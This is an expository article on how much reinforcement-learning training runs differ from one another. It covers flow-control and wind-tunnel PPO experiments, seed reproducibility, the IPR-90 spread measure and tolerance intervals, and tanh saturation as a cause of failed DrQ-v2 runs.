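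The results of the three PPO agents have a standard deviation of 3.92, so the standard error of their mean is 3.92/√3 = 2.26. With two degrees of freedom, the 95 percent multiplier is 4.30, which gives a margin of about 9.7 points. Kong and Fresca therefore report an interval from −6.10 to 13.35, which includes zero.

The 12 PPO rollouts are not independent, because the four rollouts of each agent resemble each other. By the law of total variance, differences between the agents' means account for about 89 percent of the variance among the 12 results. The standard deviation of the 12 results is 3.54, so treating them as independent would give a standard error of 3.54/√12 = 1.02 and an interval of about 1.4 to 5.9, which is too narrow and excludes zero. Testing the same three agents from a hundred starting states would hardly narrow the correct interval. Eight agents with the same mean and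 spread would reduce the margin of error to about 3.3 points, just enough to exclude zero.

The control law also varies between fitting runs. When Kong and Fresca repeated the fitting with three seeds, the timing was 143.5, 164.3 and 146.0 degrees of the vortex cycle, a difference that changed performance by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of 0.14 describes one version of the law on different starting states, so it does not include this variation.

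A few seeds can be enough to show that one controller is better when the difference is very large. In simulated two-dimensional turbulence, four PPO agents reduced enstrophy, the mean square of the fluid's local rotation, by 12.88, 21.21, 26.82 and 61.61 percent. A controller built by Kong and Fresca averaged 82.01 percent over eight seeds. The 95 percent interval for the difference in mean reduction runs from 17 to 85 percentage points, so their controller is clearly better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its eight results lie within half a percentage point of each other, partly because its design keeps every action within five degrees of a fixed direction. All eight also share one learned model and one set of measurements.

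PPO's scores vary more on some flows than on others. On a group of three cylinders whose wake does not oscillate, three agents scored between 17.28 and 17.88 percent. Each had trained for 120,320 steps, almost four times as many as the single-cylinder agents, whose scores were still changing when training stopped.

### Two kinds of return in a wind tunnel

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026) trained PPO agents in a physical wind tunnel with air moving at 20 meters per second. The air passes over a downward ramp, where it tends to detach from the surface and flow backward. Valves near the top of the ramp release pulses of compressed air to keep the flow attached. Every 6 milliseconds, the policy receives the reading of one sensor on the ramp and opens or closes all the valves together. The reward is +1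 if the air at the sensor is then moving forward and −1 if backward.

The two agents used different returns. The infinite-horizon agent used the discounted sum of all remaining rewards in the 1,000-step episode, with γ = 0.995. The finite-horizon agent added up only the next four rewards, without discounting. Four steps last 24 milliseconds, about as long as the flow takes to respond to a pulse.

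The shorter sum makes it easier to tell which actions helped. Suppose successive rewards are independent and have the same variance. The sum of four rewards then has four times the variance of a single reward, while the discounted sum over a long episode has about 1/(1 − 0.995²), or 100, times the variance of a single reward. Most of that larger variance comes from turbulence that the action did not cause. The drawback is that the finite-horizon agent is not rewarded or penalized for anything that happens after 24 milliseconds.

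Both agents began by opening the valves about half the time. Within about 20 episodes, or two minutes of airflow, the finite-horizon agent settled on opening them much less often, and its performance then stayed near its best level. The infinite-horizon agent kept changing how often it opened the valves throughout all 500 episodes. Avdiiv and colleagues repeated each training run twice but stopped the repeats after 100 episodes, so the evidence after that point comes from one run of each kind.

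Experimenters cannot return the air in a wind tunnel to an earlier turbulent state, so they cannot run paired tests like those on the cylinder. Avdiiv and colleagues instead took a finite-horizon agent after 100 training episodes and ran it for ten minutes (100,000 steps), a hundred times the length of a training episode. Air at the sensor moved forward about 53 percent of the time, roughly one percentage point more than with regular pulses at the best known setting. Farther up the ramp, the regular pulses worked better. The confidence intervals cover only fluctuations during each ten-minute run, so they do not show whether a second trained agent would also have beaten the regular pulses, and with a lead of one point it might not have.

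### The cost of another agent

On the cylinder, testing an agent from one more starting state takes 600 control steps, including the uncontrolled run for comparison. Training one more agent takes 32,768 steps, about 55 times as many. A researcher with limited computing time will therefore tend to add starting states before training runs, and the published evidence likewise covers more starting states than training runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni, 2026) lists the heavy computation simulations require and the randomness of learning among the difficulties of evaluating these controllers.

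The imbalance is likely to grow as simulations become more realistic. On one high-end graphics processor, FluidGym takes about 2 seconds per control step for a two-dimensional cylinder and 53 seconds for a three-dimensional wing section, so a training run of 100,000 steps would take a little over two days for the cylinder and 61 days for the wing. High-speed flows with shock waves also take a lot of computation to simulate. Jagtap (2026) notes in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* that most reported successes still come from two-dimensional simulations at low Reynolds numbers.

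Learned models can make extra training runs practical. Linot and colleagues needed more than a month to train one agent for 1,000 episodes in the full simulation of Couette flow. In their learned model, an episode took 3.7 seconds, so 10,000 episodes took about ten hours, and training nine more agents would have taken about four days. All these agents would have been trained on the same model's errors, so measuring the full run-to-run spread would also require refitting the model. Training in the wind tunnel is faster still because the flow doesn't have to be simulated. A hundred training episodes take ten minutes of airflow, so ten agents would need less than two hours.

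## A hundred training runs on each of 59 simulated tasks

Simulated walkers and pendulums take far less computing time than fluid flows, yet researchers long compared algorithms on them using only a handful of training runs. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* that such comparisons can mislead. They used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train ten agents on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed between runs. They then split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages differed so much that a reader shown only those curves would have taken them for two different algorithms. A t-test, a standard test for a difference between means, gave p = 0.0016. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same procedure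 gave p = 0.18, which is no clear difference.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports the same p-value and a t statistic of the same magnitude for Half-Cheetah, so the two papers appear to describe one experiment rather than a replication. The p-value of 0.0016, or about once in 625, also overstates how unusual the split was. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided division will come up about once in 126 random splits.

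The warning doesn't depend on the exact odds, because many papers of the time gave readers even less evidence. Henderson and colleagues cite some that averaged fewer than five runs, or that reported only the best few. Islam and colleagues found that the code library they were using included a routine for searching for the best seed. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper.

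Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that 3 to 10 runs were still typical. They trained five algorithms a hundred times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from the results, treating each sample as a separate study. The median score varied so much between samples that a study would have needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate it well. They also reanalyzed published results on six simulated control tasks and found that most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

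Tanaka and Mahmood measured how much training runs differ from one another, whereas the work above examines how well a few runs estimate an algorithm's average. They trained PPO and SAC a hundred times each on each of 59 tasks, producing 11,800 agents. In each task a simulated body, such as a pendulum, a walker or a dog, has to balance, move or handle an object for up to 1,000 steps. Of these tasks, 48 come from the DeepMind Control Suite, and their returns always lie between 0 and 1,000. The other 11, including Half-Cheetah and Hopper, run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and their returns have no fixed scale. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million.

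### Why the usual error bars mislead

Most papers show the mean over runs with its standard error or a confidence interval. The standard error and the confidence interval both shrink with more runs, even though the agents differ from one another as much as before. In Tanaka and Mahmood's plots of a hundred runs, the standard error band is often too thin to see.

Bootstrapping, a popular way to compute confidence intervals, draws n results at random from the n available, allowing duplicates, and computes their mean. It does this thousands of times, and the interval contains the middle 95 percent of those means. Bootstrapping requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but the interval still describes only uncertainty about the mean.

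The standard deviation does not shrink toward zero, so it does measure spread, but it can mislead readers who interpret it as a range. In a Gaussian distribution, about 68 percent of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, but most of Tanaka and Mahmood's distributions did not have that shape. They used the Shapiro-Wilk test to check the results for each algorithm on each task for departures from a Gaussian. Only about 32 percent of cases showed no significant departure, and even some of those may not be Gaussian, since a test can miss a departure. Many of the distributions had one long tail, and others had two separate peaks.

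On pendulum swing-up, the 30 percent of PPO runs that failed formed a separate peak close to zero, more than one standard deviation from the mean.

This happens whenever a minority of runs fail and the scores within each group, failed and successful, are close together. Let q be the share of runs that fail and d the gap in score between the groups. The mean then lies (1 − q)d above the failures, and the standard deviation is d√(q(1 − q)), which is smaller than that distance whenever q is below one half. If 30 percent of runs score 0 and the rest 800, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation 367, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 193 to 927. It excludes every failed run, and its upper end is higher than any run scored.

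Plots of learning curves have a similar problem. They usually show the average of all runs at each point in training. If the runs form two groups, the average curve falls between them, at a level of performance no agent had. Tanaka and Mahmood draw every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of overall performance.

### A range that covers most runs

They propose a measure called min-max IPR-90, where IPR stands for inter-percentile range:

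min-max IPR-90 = (P₉₅ − P₅)/(M − m) × 100%

P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' results, and m and M are the lowest and highest possible returns on the task. If 21 runs are sorted from worst to best, the second-worst is the 5th percentile and the second-best is the 95th, under the usual rule for computing percentiles. If these two score 310 and 870 on a task with returns from 0 to 1,000, the figure is (870 − 310)/1,000, or 56 percent. The worst and best runs don't affect it, so one freak result can't change it much.

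The denominator makes tasks comparable, but it is fixed only for the DeepMind tasks. For the MuJoCo tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments, which were 13 and 3,749 on Hopper. If a later study included a better algorithm, the highest return would rise, and the IPR-90 of every older algorithm would fall even though its agents had not changed.

Chan and colleagues had already measured spread in other ways, using the interquartile range (the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile) and the conditional value at risk (the average over a chosen share of the worst runs). *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still builds on their measures. The table below applies several measures to an invented task on which a successful run always scores 800 out of a possible 1,000 and a failed run always scores 0. Each column describes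 a hundred runs.

| Measure | 4 runs fail | 20 runs fail | 30 runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 768 | 640 | 560 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | ±31 | ±63 | ±73 |
| Standard deviation | 157 | 320 | 367 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Min-max IPR-90 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Average of the worst 5 runs | 160 | 0 | 0 |

The interquartile range is zero even when a fifth of the runs fail, which is why Chan and colleagues pair it with a measure of the worst runs. IPR-90 detects that many failures but can miss rarer ones. It is zero with four failures in a hundred runs and 80 percent with six. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN failed in about 5 percent of runs on one simple task, which is between those two rates, so two batches of a hundred runs could have very different IPR-90s. When failures are rare, the standard deviation, which Tanaka and Mahmood criticize, shows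 them more clearly than their own IPR-90, and the average of the worst runs shows them most clearly. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend using IPR-90 alongside other statistics.

A performance profile avoids choosing percentiles altogether. For every score τ, it shows the share of runs that did better than τ. Agarwal and colleagues define it for M tasks with N runs each:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ]

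Here xₘₙ is the score of run n on task m, and the bracket is 1 if the run beat τ and 0 otherwise. For one task, IPR-90 is the distance along this curve between the score that 95 percent of runs beat and the score that 5 percent beat, divided by the range of possible scores.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the profile for comparing algorithms over many tasks at once, but pooling the tasks hides how failures are distributed among them, which matters for reliability. Suppose one algorithm fails in 30 percent of its runs on each of ten tasks, and another always fails on three of the tasks and always succeeds on the other seven. Their pooled profiles can be identical, yet a user of the second algorithm knows in advance which tasks to avoid, while a user of the first risks failure in every new training run. Drawing a separate profile for each task would solve this, but Tanaka and Mahmood would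 have needed 118 of them for PPO and SAC alone, so they chose a single number per task.

### Four algorithms compared

For a wider comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood added two algorithms, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2. Both learn a model of the task and use it to plan. At every step they simulate hundreds of action sequences, each three to five steps long, and use a learned value function to estimate the reward that would follow. The comparison covers the 48 DeepMind tasks, with a hundred runs of each algorithm per task.

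| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps per run | 10 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Average IPR-90, all of training | 29% | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| Average IPR-90, last 100,000 steps | 33% | 25% | 11% | 17% |
| Median return, all of training | 29% | 26% | 40% | 41% |
| Tasks on which even good runs failed | 26 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

The median returns are averaged over all 48 tasks and given as a share of the maximum 1,000. A task counts in the last row if its 95th-percentile run returned less than 200.

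TD-MPC had the narrowest spread and one of the two highest medians, with a twentieth of PPO's training steps. So on these tasks a user doesn't have to trade performance for consistency. TD-MPC2 is meant to be more robust across tasks than TD-MPC, but its runs differed more from one another. On one version of the cart-pole task, for example, its 5th-percentile run clearly failed. Tanaka and Mahmood do not explain why the newer algorithm varies more.

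They compare all four algorithms with an IPR-90 of 5 percent, the largest they found in supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. For that figure, they trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, classify small photographs and detect objects, a hundred times each. TD-MPC's average IPR-90 is more than twice the 5 percent figure.

The 5 percent yardstick is a heuristic, as they acknowledge, and a demanding one. A supervised network sees the same examples in every run, while a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, so an early difference between two agents also changes what they learn from. The 5 percent figure also has no special meaning for a controller. A spread of 50 points out of 1,000 may be harmless if all the agents keep a walking robot upright and differ only in speed, but it would matter more if the lower-scoring agents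 sometimes fell.

The comparison of IPR-90 also leaves out 27 of the 48 tasks. If an algorithm fails on every run, all its scores are close to zero and their spread is tiny, so it looks very consistent. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore excluded any task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile score was below 200. Every algorithm could learn the remaining 21 tasks at least sometimes.

A second average for each algorithm covers all the tasks on which that algorithm passed the threshold. It was 28 percent for PPO, 19 percent for SAC, 13 percent for TD-MPC and 18 percent for TD-MPC2. The order stayed the same, although the averages now cover different sets of tasks, with 31 tasks for TD-MPC and only 22 for PPO. Neither average measures how consistent the algorithms would be on tasks they rarely or never learned.

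How performance is measured also matters. Tanaka and Mahmood use the average return over every episode of training, so slow learning lowers the score even when the final policy is good. For example, two PPO runs might have returns of zero until they suddenly learn the task, and 900 per episode afterward. If one learns after 2 million steps and the other after 5 million, their averages over 10 million steps are 720 and 450. The gap is 27 percent of the possible range, although the final policies are equally good.

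This measure suits a robot that learns while it works, because its poor performance during training matters. Someone who trains in a simulator and deploys only the final policy needs the spread at the end of training. The row for the last 100,000 steps is closer to that. PPO and SAC have a wider spread there than over the whole of training, so their runs did not just reach the same level at different times. But these returns still come from agents that were learning and exploring, and 100,000 steps are the last 1 percent of a PPO run and the last 20 percent of a TD-MPC run.

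Averages also hide large differences between tasks. When PPO learned to make a walker stand, its runs ranged from about 200 to 900, while both versions of TD-MPC had very little spread on the same task. The spread also depends on the settings. Tanaka and Mahmood used one default configuration of PPO and SAC throughout, and adding normalization to the networks narrowed PPO's spread but mostly left SAC's unchanged.

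An algorithm can improve greatly on average without becoming much more consistent. Tanaka and Mahmood also compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved version, on five Atari games. Rainbow's median score was more than twice as high, and its 5th percentile was on average above DQN's 95th. But the average IPR-90 fell only from 17 to 14 percent.

### How many runs a percentile needs

Five runs are too few to estimate the 5th percentile of an algorithm's performance. There is a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) that none of them is among the worst 5 percent of the algorithm's runs. It takes at least 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

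Software will still compute a 5th percentile from five runs by interpolating between the worst and the second-worst. The resulting IPR-90 is always a little narrower than the range from the worst run to the best, and even that range is usually too narrow. On average, the range of n independent results covers (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the distribution, which is two thirds for five runs.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which allow for this. A tolerance interval is a range that contains at least a chosen share of all the agents an algorithm could produce, with a chosen level of confidence. The method starts from the percentiles of the sample and widens the interval to account for the limited number of runs. As the number of runs grows, the widening disappears and the interval approaches the true range.

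The calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the interval extends from the lowest to the highest of n runs, the probability that it covers at least a share β of all agents is

1 − nβⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)βⁿ

For β = 0.9, the confidence that the range covers at least 90 percent of agents is 8 percent with five runs and 26 percent with ten. It first exceeds 95 percent with 46 runs. Five or ten runs are therefore too few to give a range for 90 percent of agents with 95 percent confidence, unless one assumes a particular distribution. Patterson and colleagues used 50 runs for their own example.

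Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals harder to interpret than necessary and leave out the widening. This is a reasonable simplification with a hundred runs, though some uncertainty remains. With about 97 percent confidence, the true 5th percentile lies between the lowest and the tenth-lowest results. If those ten results include both failures and successes, another hundred runs could easily have given a very different IPR-90.

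They accept that their measure needs many runs and is less suitable when a single run is very expensive. They add that even with five runs, percentiles represent the observed results more faithfully than a standard deviation does. That is true, but percentiles of five results are little help in predicting how another run would turn out. A study limited to five runs can print all five scores, which take up no more space than a summary and which readers can't mistake for an estimate of the tail.

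### What a fixed seed reproduces

Using the same seed every time does not necessarily remove the spread. In the usual setup, the policy and the simulator run as separate programs and exchange messages, and small variations in timing make even runs with the same seed diverge. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) describes a training system built around Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. It runs the policy and the simulator in one process, so each action always takes effect at the next physics step.

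They used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover, for 500,000 steps per run. Five runs shared one seed and five had different seeds. Every saved policy then flew the same 20 test episodes:

| | Final return, mean ± standard deviation | Saved policies identical across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs, same seed | 18.43 ± 0.00 | 100% |
| Five runs, different seeds | 18.08 ± 1.27 | 0% |

The five runs with the same seed produced the same network weights at every checkpoint, so they contain no more information than one run. Their score of 18.43 is a single draw from a distribution whose standard deviation is about 1.27, and reporting it as 18.43 ± 0.00 over five runs would make PPO look perfectly reliable on this task. The estimate of 1.27 is itself rough. With five runs and a Gaussian distribution, a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation extends from about 0.8 to 3.6. Haridevan and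 colleagues also kept the simulator's own seed fixed in both groups, so results might differ more between runs if everything random varied.

Exact repetition also lets an engineer repeat a failed run to find where it went wrong. When two versions of a program give different results, it rules out random variation between reruns as the cause. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a fixed seed can't show whether an algorithm would do well with other seeds, and a particular set of seeds may favor one algorithm over another.

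Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how little randomness it takes to make training runs differ. They wrote a fully deterministic version of DQN for the Atari game Breakout, and five runs were identical. They then let one source of randomness vary at a time, again with five runs each. When only the initial weights varied, the standard deviation of the final scores was 44 percent of the mean. It was 17 percent when only the random exploratory moves varied.

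The most surprising source of variation was the graphics processor. By default it doesn't always perform calculations in the same way, which leads to tiny rounding differences. For tens of thousands of steps, these differences were too small to change any action. Eventually two agents chose different moves, saw different parts of the game and learned from different data. By the end of training, the standard deviation had reached 12 percent of the mean. With five runs per source, the exact ranking of the sources is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of initial weights and exploration.

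They also ran the deterministic program on two computers with different graphics processors and software. Each computer reproduced its own results exactly, but the learning curves differed between the two. A seed that gives a good agent on one machine may therefore give a worse one on another, so anyone who wants to keep a good agent has to save its weights and not just its seed.

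## Why some training runs fail completely

Rerunning a failed seed reproduces the failure but does not explain it. Bjorck and colleagues looked for the cause in DrQ-v2, a version of DDPG that learns from camera images. They chose five simulated tasks on which DrQ-v2's published scores varied widely relative to their mean: making a two-legged walker walk, a one-legged robot hop, a finger turn an object, an arm reach a small target, and an acrobot (a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint) swing up. They trained 40 agents on each task, for 1,000 episodes each.

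On the walking task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of these learned nothing in the next 500 either. Because the failed runs fell behind early, Bjorck and colleagues looked for a cause near the start of training.

### Causes that the tests ruled out

Every agent starts with random network weights and some experience from random actions, but this starting point does not seem to explain why some runs fail. For each task, Bjorck and colleagues created ten starting points and trained two agents from each, with all later randomness independent. The correlation between the paired agents' scores therefore estimates the share of the variance that comes from the starting point, and it was close to zero on every task.

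With only ten pairs, a measured correlation of zero at any one moment in training is compatible with true values from about −0.63 to 0.63. The test therefore can't exclude a moderate effect on a single task, but similar results on all five tasks make a dominant effect unlikely.

Nagarajan and colleagues varied only the initial weights of their DQN agents, and the agents still differed widely, so different weights are enough to make runs diverge. Bjorck and colleagues held the weights fixed within each pair and found that the remaining randomness is enough too. If training amplifies small differences, we should expect both results, and no set of initial weights will reliably produce good runs.

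Another possible explanation was that the tasks reward only very precise behavior, which some runs never found. To test this, Bjorck and colleagues replaced a growing share of trained policies' actions with random ones. The scores fell gradually, so a good policy can tolerate many wrong actions. This is weaker evidence about an untrained agent, which has to find such a policy first.

The image processing could also have been at fault. An agent with poor image features can't learn a good policy, and a poor policy produces few images useful for learning better features. Bjorck and colleagues started new agents with image-processing layers copied from a good run halfway through its training. The average standard deviation over the five tasks barely changed, from 181 to 174. On the walking task it was 429, compared with 350 for ordinary agents, so runs were still failing.

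The limited number of test episodes mattered little for the walker but might have mattered more on other tasks. For the arm, the variance was about 35,000 between agents and 176,000 between episodes of the same agent. Even so, testing each agent on 100 episodes instead of ten would have lowered the standard deviation of the scores by only about a sixth.

### A policy stuck at full force

Bjorck and colleagues then compared what happened inside successful and failed runs. Each motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, but the last layer of the actor can produce any number z. The agent converts z into an action with the function a = tanh(z), which is steep around zero and flattens out toward −1 and 1. To improve the policy, training works backward from the critic's estimate Q to each weight θ in the actor:

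∂Q/∂θ = ∂Q/∂a × (1 − tanh²(z)) × ∂z/∂θ

(With several motors, the contributions add up.) The middle factor is the slope of tanh:

| Input z | Action tanh(z) | Slope 1 − tanh²(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |

At an input of 5, the output is saturated, meaning it is very close to its limit, and the signal that reaches the weights is about 5,500 times weaker than at 0. Each further unit of input weakens the signal by another factor of about 7.4.

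In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the motors were almost always pushing at full force in one direction or the other. The gradient used to adjust the actor stayed very small. All the runs seem to have begun this way, but most recovered. Even the failed runs collected some reward from the start, so missing rewards were not the cause. The failed agents also kept trying different actions, because exploration noise is added after the tanh, but they could hardly adjust their policies in response.

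The problem also occurs in controllers that don't learn from images. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a flight controller whose tanh inputs grew to between 5 and 10. It attributes the saturation to high learning rates and abrupt changes in the commands. Smoothing the policy and filtering its commands kept the tanh slope at 0.6 or higher.

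Saturation alone does not mean that a run has failed. In *Beyond Distributions* (2025), 46.4 percent of the raw outputs sampled from a trained SAC policy fell where the tanh slope was below 0.05. *VRL3* (2022) found large raw outputs on a set of robot-hand tasks, with little apparent effect on scores. Some tasks require full force. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026), a cart has to come to rest at a target as fast as possible, and the best policy pushes at full force one way and then the other. Ordinary SAC averaged a return of −31.6 over ten seeds on this task, close to the optimum of −30.3.

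Shamass then added a term that passed the critic's signal to the actor without multiplying it by the slope. The cart now used close to full force for 99 percent of its actions but rarely switched direction correctly, and the return fell to −195.5. So restoring the lost signal doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Shamass notes that a small slope slows the actor's learning but doesn't change which policy the original objective favors. This fits the behavior of the walkers, most of which eventually escaped saturation.

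### Keeping the raw output small

Bjorck and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the saturation. The most effective was to normalize the last hidden layer, whose values the actor combines into z. They divide these values by their overall length:

z = w · h/‖h‖

Here h is the list of hidden values and w the list of weights. Suppose h is (30, 40) and both weights are 1. Without normalization, z is 70 and the slope is practically zero. Normalization divides h by its length, 50, to give (0.6, 0.8), which makes z 1.4 and the slope 0.22. With normalization, z can never exceed the length of w, however large the hidden values become. Growth in the earlier layers can therefore no longer saturate the output, although large weights in w still could.

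They also tried normalizing the critic the same way. The critic has no tanh at its output, but without normalization its estimates swung widely early in training, so the actor's target kept changing.

Another remedy adds a penalty of λz² to the training loss, with λ set to one millionth. The penalty pulls z toward zero with a gradient of 2λz, which doesn't pass through the tanh. If ∂Q/∂a is 1, the penalty is negligible at ordinary values of z and becomes stronger than the critic's signal when z is between 6 and 7. Training also uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, so even a tiny pull can have a substantial effect when nothing stronger opposes it. The same rescaling should enlarge a faint signal from the critic, so the tanh's small slope may not be the only reason some runs never recover.

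Learning-rate warm-up increases the size of updates steadily from zero over the first 10,000 steps, so that large early updates can't damage the networks. Gradient clipping, which caps unusually large gradients throughout training, has a similar purpose.

| Change to the agent | Mean score, five tasks | Average standard deviation, five tasks | Mean score, walking | Standard deviation, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
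| None | 404.8 | 181.0 | 769.1 | 350.1 |
| Normalized actor | 477.9 | 84.1 | 956.7 | 8.0 |
| Normalized actor and critic | 568.2 | 92.3 | 961.5 | 7.0 |
| Penalty | 468.4 | 100.3 | 956.3 | 15.4 |
| Warm-up | 384.1 | 168.5 | 670.4 | 423.4 |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | 350.7 | 187.5 | 675.6 | 425.3 |
| Combined agent | 594.0 | 81.8 | 964.2 | 6.2 |

The combined agent uses the penalty, normalizes both networks and adds some early self-supervised learning, which trains the image layers to produce matching features for neighboring video frames. Bjorck and colleagues tested each single change with ten runs per task and the combined agent with 40. They list the same figures for the unchanged agent with both sets of results.

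The unchanged agent's results on the walking task are consistent with about a fifth of its runs failing. At that rate, ten runs would include no failures about 11 percent of the time, so ten clean runs from a single variant would not be convincing. But the normalized actor, the two normalized networks and the penalty each had no failures in ten runs. Warm-up and clipping, which do not directly limit the raw output, did not prevent failures. This is good evidence that saturation caused the failures and did not just accompany them. The combined agent had no failures in 40 runs, so with 95 percent confidence its failure rate on this task is below about 7 percent.

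Limiting the output more strictly can hurt performance. In *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed normalizing the raw outputs so that their average size never exceeds 1. The acrobot has only one motor, so this rule limits its commands to tanh(1), or about 76 percent of full force, in either direction, apart from exploration noise. When Bjorck and colleagues tested the rule, the mean score on the acrobot fell from 122 to 13. Normalizing the hidden layer instead leaves full force available if the weights grow large enough.

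The walking task also accounts for most of the improvement in the average. Its standard deviation fell by 344 points with the combined agent, which is 69 percent of the total reduction over the five tasks. On the other four, the average standard deviation fell from 139 to 101, or by 27 percent:

| Task | Unchanged agent | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 76.0 | 59.0 |
| Finger | 221.2 | 183.1 |
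| Hopping | 90.3 | 40.8 |
| Reaching | 167.3 | 120.0 |
| Walking | 350.1 | 6.2 |

Bjorck and colleagues then added 16 tasks that they had not used to design the agent, with ten runs on each. Across all 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half and most mean scores rose. Scores fell on two tasks, a running cheetah and a walking quadruped, but raising the learning rate tenfold improved performance on both. The combined agent tolerates such high rates well, and on the walking task it still scored 960 at 30 times the default rate, while the unchanged agent scored 26.

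### When rewards are rare

Four of the five tasks with the widest remaining spread had sparse rewards, where the agent gets no reward until it nearly or fully succeeds. Learning can stall on these tasks even when the slope of the tanh is well above zero, because the first factor in the gradient, ∂Q/∂a, can also vanish.

Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, showed that training runs can fail even on a task that looks trivial. A point on a line earns its reward by taking one step to the left, however small. They ran DDPG with 10,000 seeds and replaced a tenth of the actions with random ones so that every run would keep finding the reward. About 1 percent of the runs still failed, and in all of these the policy always moved right at full speed.

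The actor can drift to that limit before it has received any reward. The critic then learns, correctly, that small changes to a large rightward step earn nothing. Its estimate is flat around the current action, so the actor receives no signal to change, even though the stored experience includes rewarded steps. Replacing the agent's own experience with that of a perfect policy after 20,000 steps did not free the stuck runs. Every run that found the reward in its first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87 percent of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps.

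Bjorck and colleagues identified a related problem in clipped double Q-learning, the TD3 rule that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to prevent overestimation. If rewards are rare, one critic may output zero almost everywhere, which makes the lower estimate zero too. Both critics learn from that estimate, so the other critic also moves toward zero and can lose what it had learned from the first rewards.

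Their remedy disables the rule for the critics, which learn from the average of the two estimates, while the actor still uses the lower one. On four sparse tasks, this raised the mean score from 690 to 788 and cut the average standard deviation from 248 to 143. Using the average for the actor as well lowered the mean to 505. Combining this remedy with self-supervised learning throughout training raised the mean to 837 and cut the average standard deviation to 59.

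They also tried delaying all training until the first reward, which should prevent the early drift that Matheron and colleagues described. This made little difference, perhaps because normalization and the penalty were already limiting the drift.

With the new critic rule and the longer self-supervised learning, the average standard deviation over all 21 tasks was less than a third of the original agent's. Not all of these changes carry over equally well to other algorithms. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues adopted the penalty on raw outputs for their algorithm MR.Q in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But MR.Q's critics learn from the lower estimate and its actor from the average, while Bjorck and colleagues got their best results with the reverse. When Fujimoto and colleagues switched the critics to the average, the mean scores on four benchmarks changed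 little. Those scores combine many tasks, so they could hide a larger effect on tasks with sparse rewards.

### The same remedy on PPO and SAC

Bjorck and colleagues tested only one type of agent and expected the best remedies to depend on the algorithm. In 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood tried normalization on PPO and SAC, with a hundred runs on each of their 59 tasks. They normalized the last hidden layer of the actor and critic, applied layer normalization (which rescales the values within every layer), or did both. They changed no other settings.

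They compared the min-max IPR-90, their measure of the spread between runs, before and after each change. They also compared the median score, because runs that all fail have a narrow spread too. Bjorck and colleagues had seen something similar with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input. The technique cut the average standard deviation from 181 to 105 but lowered the mean score from 405 to 279.

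For PPO, normalization generally either narrowed the spread without lowering the median much or raised the median. Using both kinds together worked best. For SAC, it mostly left the spread unchanged or widened it.

SAC may have had little saturation to correct. Its actor's objective includes an entropy term that rewards randomness. Near the action limits, tanh squeezes a wide range of raw outputs into almost the same action. This makes the policy less random, so the entropy term pushes the outputs back toward the middle. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated humanoid. With the entropy term, the raw outputs stayed mostly between −1.5 and 1.5, where tanh's slope is at least 0.18. Without it, most were beyond ±10, and the humanoid learned much less. They then normalized the outputs of an algorithm without the entropy term, and it did about as well as SAC over ten seeds on five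 tasks. If either the entropy term or normalization can keep the outputs moderate, adding normalization to ordinary SAC should change little.

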